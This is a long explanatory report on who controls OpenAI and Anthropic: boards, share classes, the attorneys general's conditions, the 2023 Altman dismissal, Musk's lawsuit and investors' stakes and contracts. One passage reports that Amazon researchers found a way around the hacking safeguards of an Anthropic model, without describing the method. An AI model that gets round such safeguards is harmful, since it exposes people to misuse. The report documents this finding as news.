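Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other shareholders can vote to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of critics, cites a clause in the company's charter that allows removal by a two-thirds vote of shareholders. They can remove at most a third of the board this way in any twelve months. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* incorrectly described the Foundation as also having the sole power to remove directors.

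If each ordinary share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes in October 2025 would have taken 66.7% of all votes. The other shareholders held 74%, so holders of 90% of those shares would have had to vote for removal. Microsoft would have had to be one of them, because the rest held only 47%. Sales of new shares have probably reduced the Foundation's stake to between 22% and 23% since then, so removal would now take about 86% of the other shares, still including Microsoft's.

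Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacements. On a board of nine, shareholders could remove three directors in a year, and the Foundation could replace them with three who hold the same views. The vote is probably more useful to shareholders as a threat, since few directors would want a public fight with the company's largest investors.

### From running the company to appointing its board

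Until 2025 the nonprofit managed the for-profit business directly. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate them. The business would control its own operations, and the nonprofit would become a charity for causes such as health care, education and science.

Investors had given OpenAI a strong reason to restructure. According to The Fletcher School, they provided $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional business without profit caps. The nonprofit could legally refuse, but its company might then have owed investors that money.

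Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI announced a revised plan in May 2025 and completed it in October.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
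| Nonprofit's role | Manages the business | Separate charity | Appoints the company's board and oversees safety |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion of shares | 26% at the start, plus a right to more shares later |
| What comes first | The mission | No priority for the mission | The mission in safety decisions, a balance in others |
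| Control over AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | Only through its safety powers and its choice of directors |

### What OpenAI promised the two states

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. They act for a charity's beneficiaries, who have no shares or votes. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity".

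Bonta's office signed its agreement with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025. Jennings announced the next day that she would not object to the reorganisation either. Their conditions are largely the same.

On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or ...". The Foundation is also a stockholder, so they can't justify releasing a risky model by the money it would bring the Foundation. In decisions about prices or new offices, however, they weigh the mission against stockholders' interests, as in any public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain criticized the safety rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission could also conflict.

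The Safety and Security Committee, part of the Foundation's board, can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. For example, it could block a model whose hacking ability tested just below the level at which OpenAI's rules forbid a launch.

The committee's powers come partly from a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote its assessment a year later. The California agreement provides for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety matters, in line with earlier practice. Without the resolution, outsiders can't tell which releases need approval in advance.

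Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they don't work for the company and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's own board decides who meets this test.

The directors can be independent of management and still sit on both boards. In October 2025, seven of the Foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company, so when the Foundation's board considers replacing the company's directors, most of its members are deciding whether to keep themselves in office. OpenAI says the overlap avoids fragmented governance. The agreement requires annual training on the directors' separate duties, and the company's chief compliance officer provides this training with outside lawyers.

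The exception was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and its safety committee in September 2026. Christiano (2026) doesn't say in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* whether he fills that second seat. If he stays off the company's board, he would meet Delaware's condition, which requires only two such directors. California's condition requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano wouldn't count.

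Christiano may make the committee harder to ignore. He writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a significant cut in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice must include all the material facts, and Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He has time to object but no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop the change.

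The simplest way to end the Foundation's control is for its board to give up the Class N shares, but the list doesn't mention this. Giving up the shares would probably count as a "change of control", but the agreement doesn't define that term.

| Promise | Who applies it day to day | What an attorney general could do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mission counts in safety decisions | OpenAI Group's directors, whom the Foundation can replace | Act against the Foundation if it tolerates violations |
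| The committee can stop a release | The Safety and Security Committee | Act if its members neglect their duty to the mission |
| Most company directors are independent | OpenAI Group's board | Challenge a decision that someone is independent |
| Advance notice of major changes | The Foundation | Ask a court to block the change |

California's agreement is with the nonprofit, not OpenAI Group. If the company broke a promise, Attorney General Bonta would sue the nonprofit in San Francisco Superior Court, and the nonprofit would have to make the company comply. A deputy general counsel at OpenAI's operating company signed for the nonprofit, so the two organisations were hardly independent of each other. Neither side can end the agreement alone. Employees, users and Microsoft are not parties to it, so they probably couldn't enforce it.

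Bonta can also retire or lose an election, and a successor might take less interest in OpenAI. The agreement reduces this risk a little by requiring members of the nonprofit's strategy committee to be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company executives every quarter.

### What happened in November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board already had the legal power to choose who ran the company, and it used that power to dismiss Sam Altman. It reversed the decision within five days.

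The board removed Altman as chief executive on Friday, 17 November. Microsoft had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only shortly before the public did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day. On Monday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. Altman returned on 22 November, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

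The employees had the most direct power, because the board controlled the models and contracts but couldn't make anyone work on them. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Their letter may therefore have reflected financial interest as well as loyalty to him.

Microsoft made the employees' threat much easier to believe. It had data centres and a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so a team that moved there could have resumed its work fairly quickly. Other companies would have hired OpenAI's researchers, but chips were scarce in 2023, and few could have offered the whole team enough computing power. But if the employees had wanted to stay, Microsoft's offer would have attracted only a few people.

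Other investors also wanted Altman back. Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit, but they had no votes and little legal control over a nonprofit's board. They could refuse to put in more money or back out of the share sale. That would have hurt OpenAI over the following months, whereas the threatened walkout could have emptied the company within days.

The employees, with Microsoft's help, therefore probably decided the outcome, although neither had a vote. Their influence depended more on people than on shares. ALZA's researchers had likewise defeated Ciba-Geigy's formal control by refusing to cooperate.

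The board got some of what it wanted, since Altman didn't immediately regain his board seat and accepted an investigation into the events. The directors had given employees very little explanation for dismissing him. A board with a clear public case might have kept more employees on its side.

Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's new board, which gave it a better chance of hearing about a future crisis in advance. It gave up the seat in July 2024, saying it was confident in the new board's progress. Competition authorities were examining the partnership at the time, which gave Microsoft another reason to leave.

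If the board dismissed a chief executive today, employees could still threaten to leave. They may have more to lose from a crisis than before, because they now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their value. The safety committee can instead delay a single model without dismissing anyone, which is less likely to cause a mass walkout.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it until 2017, sued in 2024. He argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust (a duty to use donations for their intended purpose) and had unjustly enriched themselves. He also accused Microsoft of helping them through its $10 billion investment in 2023.

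Musk asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A complete victory could have undone the October 2025 reorganisation, including Microsoft's shareholding.

The main question at trial was whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years from when he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach. OpenAI argued that he was too late because he stopped donating in 2017 and the for-profit business began in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until the 2023 investment. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to decide the question before trial because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

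On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that Judge Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case.

Reports differ slightly on why Microsoft won. The Daily Journal wrote that the jury found in Microsoft's favour because the claim against it was filed too late, whereas Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jurors never needed to consider that claim. In either case, Microsoft couldn't be liable for helping with a breach if the main claim failed.

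The Decoder (2026) reports that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling on an appeal had become public by early December 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would find it hard to win on appeal. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial court's findings of fact, and she had treated the timing as a factual question.

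The verdict therefore didn't settle whether the conversion was faithful to OpenAI's founding purpose. Musk called it a "calendar technicality". That fairly describes what the jury decided, though time limits protect people from having to defend old decisions indefinitely. The attorneys general can still go to court. Bonta reserved all his rights in the agreement and based his decision not to object on OpenAI's information being accurate.

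### Did the conversion weaken the mission?

Critics compare the new structure with the capped-profit structure OpenAI adopted in 2019. OpenAI points out that the Foundation now owns far more of the company than the 2% it reportedly held before.

Whether the old or new terms are better for the Foundation depends on how much money OpenAI makes. Suppose that under the old terms the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $500 billion in distributed profit and everything after that. The $500 billion figure is hypothetical because OpenAI has not published the combined caps.

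| Total profit distributed | Nonprofit's share under the old terms | 26% of the total |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $8 billion | $104 billion |
| $662 billion | $172 billion | $172 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.51 trillion | $520 billion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms unless OpenAI becomes extraordinarily profitable. But OpenAI created the caps for that case, so that the gains from AGI would go to the public. The example also leaves out dilution, which has already reduced the Foundation's 26% stake.

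A warrant may make up part of the difference by entitling the Foundation to more shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the price has only about doubled since October 2025. OpenAI has not said how many shares the Foundation could receive, so outsiders cannot calculate the warrant's value. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant rewards the Foundation for speed when the public might benefit from caution.

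OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the nonprofit would stay in control and become a major shareholder. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has since announced a $25 billion commitment to health research and technical work on AI resilience, which means reducing AI's risks. It lists both among its first programmes. Its shares would be worth about $280 billion at the latest valuation, but it has to sell some of them or receive dividends before it can spend that money.

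More money doesn't resolve the objection about control. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to overrule the company's leadership in November 2023, which weakens his claim about the past. But the attempt failed, so it also supports his doubts about control. Public Citizen had argued in an earlier letter to both attorneys general, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since November 2023.

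Not For Private Gain is less dismissive. It expresses regret that the nonprofit no longer governs AGI, a role OpenAI had once reserved for it, but calls the final terms a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 proposal. That seems right, because although the nonprofit lost direct control of the business, it has enforceable safety powers that the earlier proposal would have taken away. The clearest evidence that those powers work would be the committee delaying a valuable model against management's wishes.

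The group also wants the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. A few part-time directors can't examine every important decision at a company with thousands of employees, and if they depend on its managers for information, they may seldom make good use of their power to stop a release.

### The planned stock market listing

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Confidential filing lets US regulators review draft documents before investors see them, but the company must publish its filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the listing could come as soon as 2027.

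The two bankers are David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY. They joined both boards in July, which increased the overlap between the boards.

The confidential filing leaves several facts about control undisclosed:

- the exact current stakes of the Foundation, Microsoft and other large shareholders
- the number of shares the Foundation could receive through its warrant
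- the full terms of the safety committee's authority
- the cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft
- any changes to voting rights that OpenAI plans to make before the listing.

A public prospectus would probably settle the stakes and voting rights. It might leave out some commercial terms, as Anthropic's did.

Before buying shares, new investors could demand a say in choosing directors. OpenAI couldn't agree to this without the Foundation's approval, and the Foundation would have to notify California at least 21 days before giving up its exclusive right to appoint the board.

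## Amazon, Google and Anthropic: large stakes without votes

Anthropic published its main shareholders' stakes when it listed in November 2026. Until then, outsiders knew Google's percentage only from court filings, which The New York Times reported on in March 2025. The filings showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own at most 15%, and had no votes, board seat or board observer.

No court case revealed Amazon's percentage stake in Anthropic. In June 2026, Fortune reported outside estimates that valued the stake at $135 billion to $160 billion, or 14% to 17% of Anthropic's $965 billion valuation at the time.

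### The stakes at the listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each. Lichtenberg gives these figures from the final prospectus:

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shares held | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion |
| Percentage of shares | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Ordinary votes | None | None |

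All these shares are Class N, which carries the same cash-flow rights as the Class A shares the public bought but no ordinary vote. Google invested about $30 billion more after early 2025, but its percentage stake fell slightly because Anthropic kept selling new shares to others.

Amazon got a larger stake for less money because more of its money went in early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Amazon lent Anthropic $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, then bought $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in the second quarter of 2026. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Amazon's early notes convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. At $83 a share, each dollar Amazon lent was worth about $40 in shares at the lower conversion price and about $16 at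 the higher one.

These early deals also explain most of Anthropic's reported loss. EconoTimes puts its net loss for the first half of 2026 at $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes and similar promises of shares. A company that owes a lender a fixed number of shares owes more as its share price rises, though it pays out no cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months.

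Some articles give slightly higher stakes, 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google. Those figures come from a preliminary filing that assumed the public would be offered 825 million shares at $74 each. Anthropic ultimately offered 980 million at $83 (Anthropic, 2026). Google had agreed to spend a fixed $10 billion at the listing, so the higher price cut its purchase from 135 million shares to about 120 million.

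Even the final percentages are probably a little too high now. The banks that handled the sale fully used their option to buy another 147 million shares. If the prospectus left those shares out, as is usual, Amazon's stake is about 14.5% and Google's about 13.2%.

Google's purchase was part of a private sale to seven of Anthropic's suppliers, who paid $26.0 billion for Class N shares at the public price. Nvidia also committed $10 billion. Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC and the chipmaker AMD bought the rest. Anthropic received another $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees. The suppliers therefore provided about 22% of the new money, a much smaller share than in a typical circular deal.

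### Amazon's notes and the 12% cap

Amazon still holds notes convertible into about 1.54 billion more shares, worth roughly $128 billion at the listing price. Converting all of them would give it 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of the company. But Lichtenberg reports that Amazon can convert notes only while its stake stays at or below 12%, and that it chose not to waive this cap for the listing.

Amazon owns 14.6%, which appears to exceed the cap. This is probably because the cap is a percentage of a larger number of shares, including some that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

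The share counts support this. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, counted 1.84 billion shares behind Amazon's notes, about 300 million more than the 1.54 billion that remain. The difference fits Technopolis News's report that Amazon converted some of its notes for the listing. Without those 300 million shares, Amazon would have owned about 12.7% of the shares then in existence, so a 12% cap on that basis would have blocked the conversion. If Amazon converted as much as the cap allowed, the cap must have been calculated on a total of about 16.2 billion shares. This is an inference from the numbers, not a quoted contract term.

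The cap limits conversion, so it wouldn't force Amazon to sell shares it already owns. It also gives Anthropic little protection if Amazon can waive it. Amazon may prefer to wait to convert because a 23.6% stake would attract more attention from competition authorities than a 14.6% one.

### The same shares, several percentages

Amazon holds 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of Anthropic, which implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares. Google's figures imply 13.2 billion. At $83 each, roughly 13.25 billion shares are worth $1.1 trillion.

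Yet most reports gave a much higher valuation, including Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). At $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires about 18.1 billion shares. The extra 4.8 billion must be shares that Anthropic may have to issue later. Amazon's notes account for 1.54 billion of them, and employees' options and share awards probably make up much of the rest.

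A figure from before the listing gives a rough check. In October, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described 846.8 million shares as about 5% of Anthropic, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Adding the 1.4 billion shares Anthropic sold at the listing gives a little over 18 billion.

| Shares counted | Total | Amazon's shares | Amazon's percentage |
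|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 13.25 billion | 1.94 billion | 14.6% |
| Those plus Amazon's notes | 14.8 billion | 3.48 billion | About 23.6% |
| Total behind the $1.5 trillion figure | 18.1 billion | 1.94 billion | 10.7% |
| The same total, with Amazon's notes counted as Amazon's | 18.1 billion | 3.48 billion | 19.3% |

The 10.7% figure is misleading because it probably counts Amazon's notes in the company's total but not in Amazon's holding. If everyone's notes, options and awards became shares, Amazon would own about 19%.

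Mixing two rows causes a larger error. Taking 14.6% of $1.5 trillion gives $219 billion for Amazon's shares, which is $58 billion more than they were worth at the listing price.

### Who has the votes

Anthropic has five classes of shares, which Anthropic describes in its prospectus:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
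| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The letters can confuse, because OpenAI's Class N shares are the ones that appoint its directors.

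Class F is a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Public shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders while the share exists. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of the seven can control the general vote. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes normally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, and the public could decide the matter.

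The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement. Such founder control is common. Lichtenberg cites research by the finance professor Jay Ritter, which found that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Shares in such companies have also done better than comparable shares in their first three years. Founder control may not be the cause, since investors may accept it only from the most promising companies.

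The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together these are about 12.7% of the company, so Amazon and Google each own more of Anthropic than all seven founders combined. The shares give the founders at least another 9% of the general vote, for a total of about 59%.

That gap between votes and money will probably grow, because each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If they do, they will own about 2.5% of the company and still control the general vote. Under Bebchuk and colleagues' argument about small owners, a founder group that could gain $10 million from a deal at the company's expense would now benefit only if the company lost less than about $79 million. With a 2.5% stake, the limit would be about $400 million.

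On the other hand, founders with less money at stake would lose less by delaying a profitable model for safety reasons. Giving shares away doesn't always mean giving up their votes. Two contracts that Rijo found among the listing documents let Dario Amodei vote the shares of charitable shareholders, and the charities can't cancel the contracts.

Amazon and Google have one defensive right. Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class of shares vote on a charter change that would harm that class in particular. The two companies hold most of the known Class N shares, so together they could probably block such a change. They couldn't use that vote to choose a director, approve a budget or stop Anthropic from signing with another cloud provider.

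### Who chooses the directors

The trust and the founders' company can between them elect every director. The trust chooses the majority, and the founders normally choose the rest.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a writer on the forum LessWrong, describes the board as it stood in early October 2026. It had seven seats:

- Common shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.
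- Investors with voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi.
- The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat was empty.

The trust had a legal right to choose a majority of the board, but with one seat empty, its directors made up only half of the six members. Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he would have won a vote that divided the trust's directors from the other three.

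The listing ended the preferred shareholders' separate right to elect a director. Amazon and Google lost no voting power, because their preferred shares had no votes, but Anthropic's other early investors lost a director only they had chosen.

The trust has five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). It can't order Anthropic to delay a model, for example, but it can replace directors who refuse to. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

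In October, four of the trust's five places were filled, by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety, and the trustees' backgrounds support that view. Their experience may help them judge whether executives are honest and competent, but none of the four made a career in AI safety research.

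Anthropic's control arrangements also exempt it from some Nasdaq rules. Listed companies normally need independent directors on the committee that handles board nominations. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The founders therefore have some influence over nominations, in addition to their Class F votes.

### When the founders can overrule the trust

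When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to Mowshowitz, the listing documents let the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them.

OpenAI's employees defeated their board in November 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees have a formal role, so they might settle a similar dispute by voting instead. The trust is therefore weakest when the founders and employees agree. They might agree for good reasons, but most probably own shares, so a dispute over delaying a profitable model could affect their wealth.

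Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they go to work for a competitor, so a researcher who left in protest and joined another AI company would lose any say over the trust.

### What happens as the founders leave

The Class F share ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still at the company. Control could become very concentrated before then. If only three founders were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the general vote.

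Once the share disappears, the trust will still elect most of the directors, and Class A shareholders will elect the rest. The board will also split into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace all the directors at once. The trust's own share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on.

Amazon's and Google's shares will matter more at that point. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon has to sell its Anthropic shares before anyone can vote them. Microsoft's Apple shares, by contrast, were due to gain votes after three years while Microsoft still held them.

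Justice Brennan's worry that du Pont could use the threat of a sale as leverage is therefore relevant to Amazon. If Amazon sold all 1.94 billion of its shares to one buyer, that buyer would have at least 17% of the Class A votes, based on November's share counts. With Class F in place, that would be about 8.6% of the general vote, too little to outvote the founders. Without Class F, a 17% stake could be the largest voting block at shareholder meetings, though the trust would still choose most of the board. Amazon could avoid the problem by selling gradually on the stock market.

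### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Amazon and Google have stronger rights under their supply contracts than through their stakes. Anthropic must buy at least $121.3 billion of computing from Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion from Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. These minimums average about $16.5 billion a year for Google and $11 billion a year for Amazon.

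Mowshowitz reports Anthropic revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, the combined minimums of $27.5 billion equal about 41% of annual revenue. That share would fall to about a fifth if revenue doubled and rise to more than four-fifths if it halved.

Anthropic has promised money to many others too. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the first public filing, and Mowshowitz estimates that all of its computing commitments total roughly $800 billion. The prospectus leaves out some of the names. Cape Fear Advisors found a commitment of about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which Akamai disclosed but the prospectus didn't mention.

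Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion in cash before the listing. The proceeds from the public and the seven suppliers bring the total to about $249 billion before fees. That is more than Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google over the life of both contracts, but less than a third of $800 billion, so Anthropic still needs its sales to grow.

### Selling through competitors

Anthropic also depends on its cloud partners for sales. When a company buys Claude through its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account, the cloud provider bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through these marketplaces:

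| Period | Share of revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 44% |

The marketplace share of sales was 48% in the first half of 2026, so it must have fallen to about 40% in the third quarter to bring the nine-month figure down to 44%. Marketplace sales still grew, with about $7.8 billion in the first six months and $6.7 billion in the next three, but direct sales grew faster. Anthropic was becoming less dependent on the cloud companies for sales, although three months is a short period to judge from.

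The fees seem high. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that they rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Marketplace sales totaled $7.8 billion in those six months, so they can't have risen by more than that. If both figures cover the same sales, the cloud providers kept at least 35 cents of every additional dollar. Anthropic also warns that the arrangement gives the providers "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate".

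Google, for example, could see which Claude customers were increasing their spending and offer them a discount on its own Gemini models. Contracts and internal rules may forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to detect a violation. Anthropic could push customers to buy from it directly, but it might lose companies that prefer to put all their software on one cloud bill.

### Funding that depends on targets

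The investors have also promised Anthropic conditional funding. Rijo reports that $30 billion from Google can depend on revenue targets, and that Amazon's money depends on milestones for computing capacity. Amazon had $15 billion left under its $20 billion agreement at the end of June 2026, according to EconoTimes.

Google's purchases at the listing reduce the amount it must provide later under a linked agreement. If that agreement is the one with the $30 billion limit, up to $20 billion remains. Under the contract, part of the $10 billion purchase could have become a note if the shares would have taken Google over an ownership threshold. Like Amazon's cap, this let Google keep funding Anthropic without increasing its shareholding.

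Revenue targets make Google's funding less useful as insurance. If Anthropic's sales slowed, it might miss the targets and lose access to the funding while it still owed Google for computing. Amazon's funding is tied to capacity milestones, and Amazon builds much of that capacity itself, so a delay in its data centres could leave Anthropic short of both chips and money. Both risks were more serious before the listing, when Anthropic had less cash and fewer ways to raise it.

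### A call to the Treasury

In June 2026 Amazon affected Anthropic's business without using its shares or contracts. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers tested Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on 9 June, and found a way around its safeguards against hacking. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

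The next day the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice before banning foreign nationals from using the software. Anthropic withdrew its most powerful models in response.

Amazon probably didn't want this result, since it owned a large part of Anthropic and earned fees from selling Claude. According to people familiar with Amazon, Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about other developers' models. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract, so Jassy's call may have mattered mainly because of its timing. But Amazon had the expertise to find the flaw and regular contact with senior officials, neither of which depended on its votes at Anthropic.

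### Do several suppliers keep Anthropic independent?

Lina Khan, who as FTC chair opened the agency's study of these partnerships, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic similarly warns that the conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate", that the cloud providers may learn things that help their own models, and that they may put other customers first, "including competitors in which they have invested". Like the warnings in Microsoft's annual report, these are not evidence that any of this has happened.

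The last warning applies to Amazon, which owns about 5% of OpenAI. But Amazon's larger stake in Anthropic gives it a reason to favour that company. If $100 of profit moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon's share of it would rise from about $5 to $14.60. Microsoft has the opposite incentive because it owns perhaps 23% of OpenAI and a much smaller stake in Anthropic. Either company might still favour whichever developer pays it more for computing.

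Defenders of the arrangement can point out that Anthropic raised over $50 billion from Amazon and Google without giving them a director or an ordinary vote, and that it has several suppliers of computing capacity. A statement published by GIC, an investment fund owned by Singapore's government, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and five from Google and Broadcom, as well as access to SpaceX's data centres. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The statement also describes Claude as the first leading model available on all three of the largest clouds.

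Having both Amazon and Google as cloud providers gives Anthropic an advantage in bargaining. If Amazon raised its prices or delivered late, Anthropic could send new work to Google, and customers could still buy Claude there. OpenAI had no such choice while Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. The UK's competition authority reviewed the Amazon and Google partnerships separately in 2024, and neither review led to an in-depth investigation.

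The protection has limits. Amazon remains Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner, and software written for Amazon's chips needs work before it runs well on Google's. When chips are scarce, another supplier may have none to spare. The minimum purchases also weaken any threat to leave, because Anthropic would still have to pay for Amazon's capacity as Amazon delivered it. Anthropic could place new business elsewhere quite quickly, but it couldn't withdraw the purchases it has already promised to Google until 2033 or to Amazon until 2036.

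## How competition authorities have judged these deals

A competition authority usually has to show that a deal counts as a merger under its own law before it can assess whether the deal harms competition. Most of the decisions about cloud companies and AI developers addressed only whether the deal was a merger. The legal tests differ, so Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI involved enough influence to count as a merger under German law but not under EU law.

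### How much influence makes a merger

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another's policy, meaning its strategy and commercial aims. The two higher levels of control are de facto control, where the investor can in practice decide the policy, and a controlling interest, which normally means a majority of the votes. The CMA can also review an investor's move from one level to a higher one.

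The deal must also have a large enough connection to the UK. In 2024 this meant that the target had UK sales of more than £70 million, or that the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service there. The CMA normally has four months to start an in-depth investigation of a completed deal, counted from its completion or from when the main facts become public.

The European Commission can review a deal only if the investor gains lasting, decisive influence. A veto over the budget, the business plan or senior appointments can be enough, but ordinary investor protections are not. Under the Commission's guidance, a very important long-term supply contract or loan can also give a supplier control if the supplier has a structural link to the customer, such as shares. A cloud provider without votes could therefore in principle control a developer under EU law if the developer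 depended on it heavily enough.

German merger law can apply when an investor gains only competitively significant influence, which is less than control. The deal must also meet a size test, one version of which covers deals worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany.

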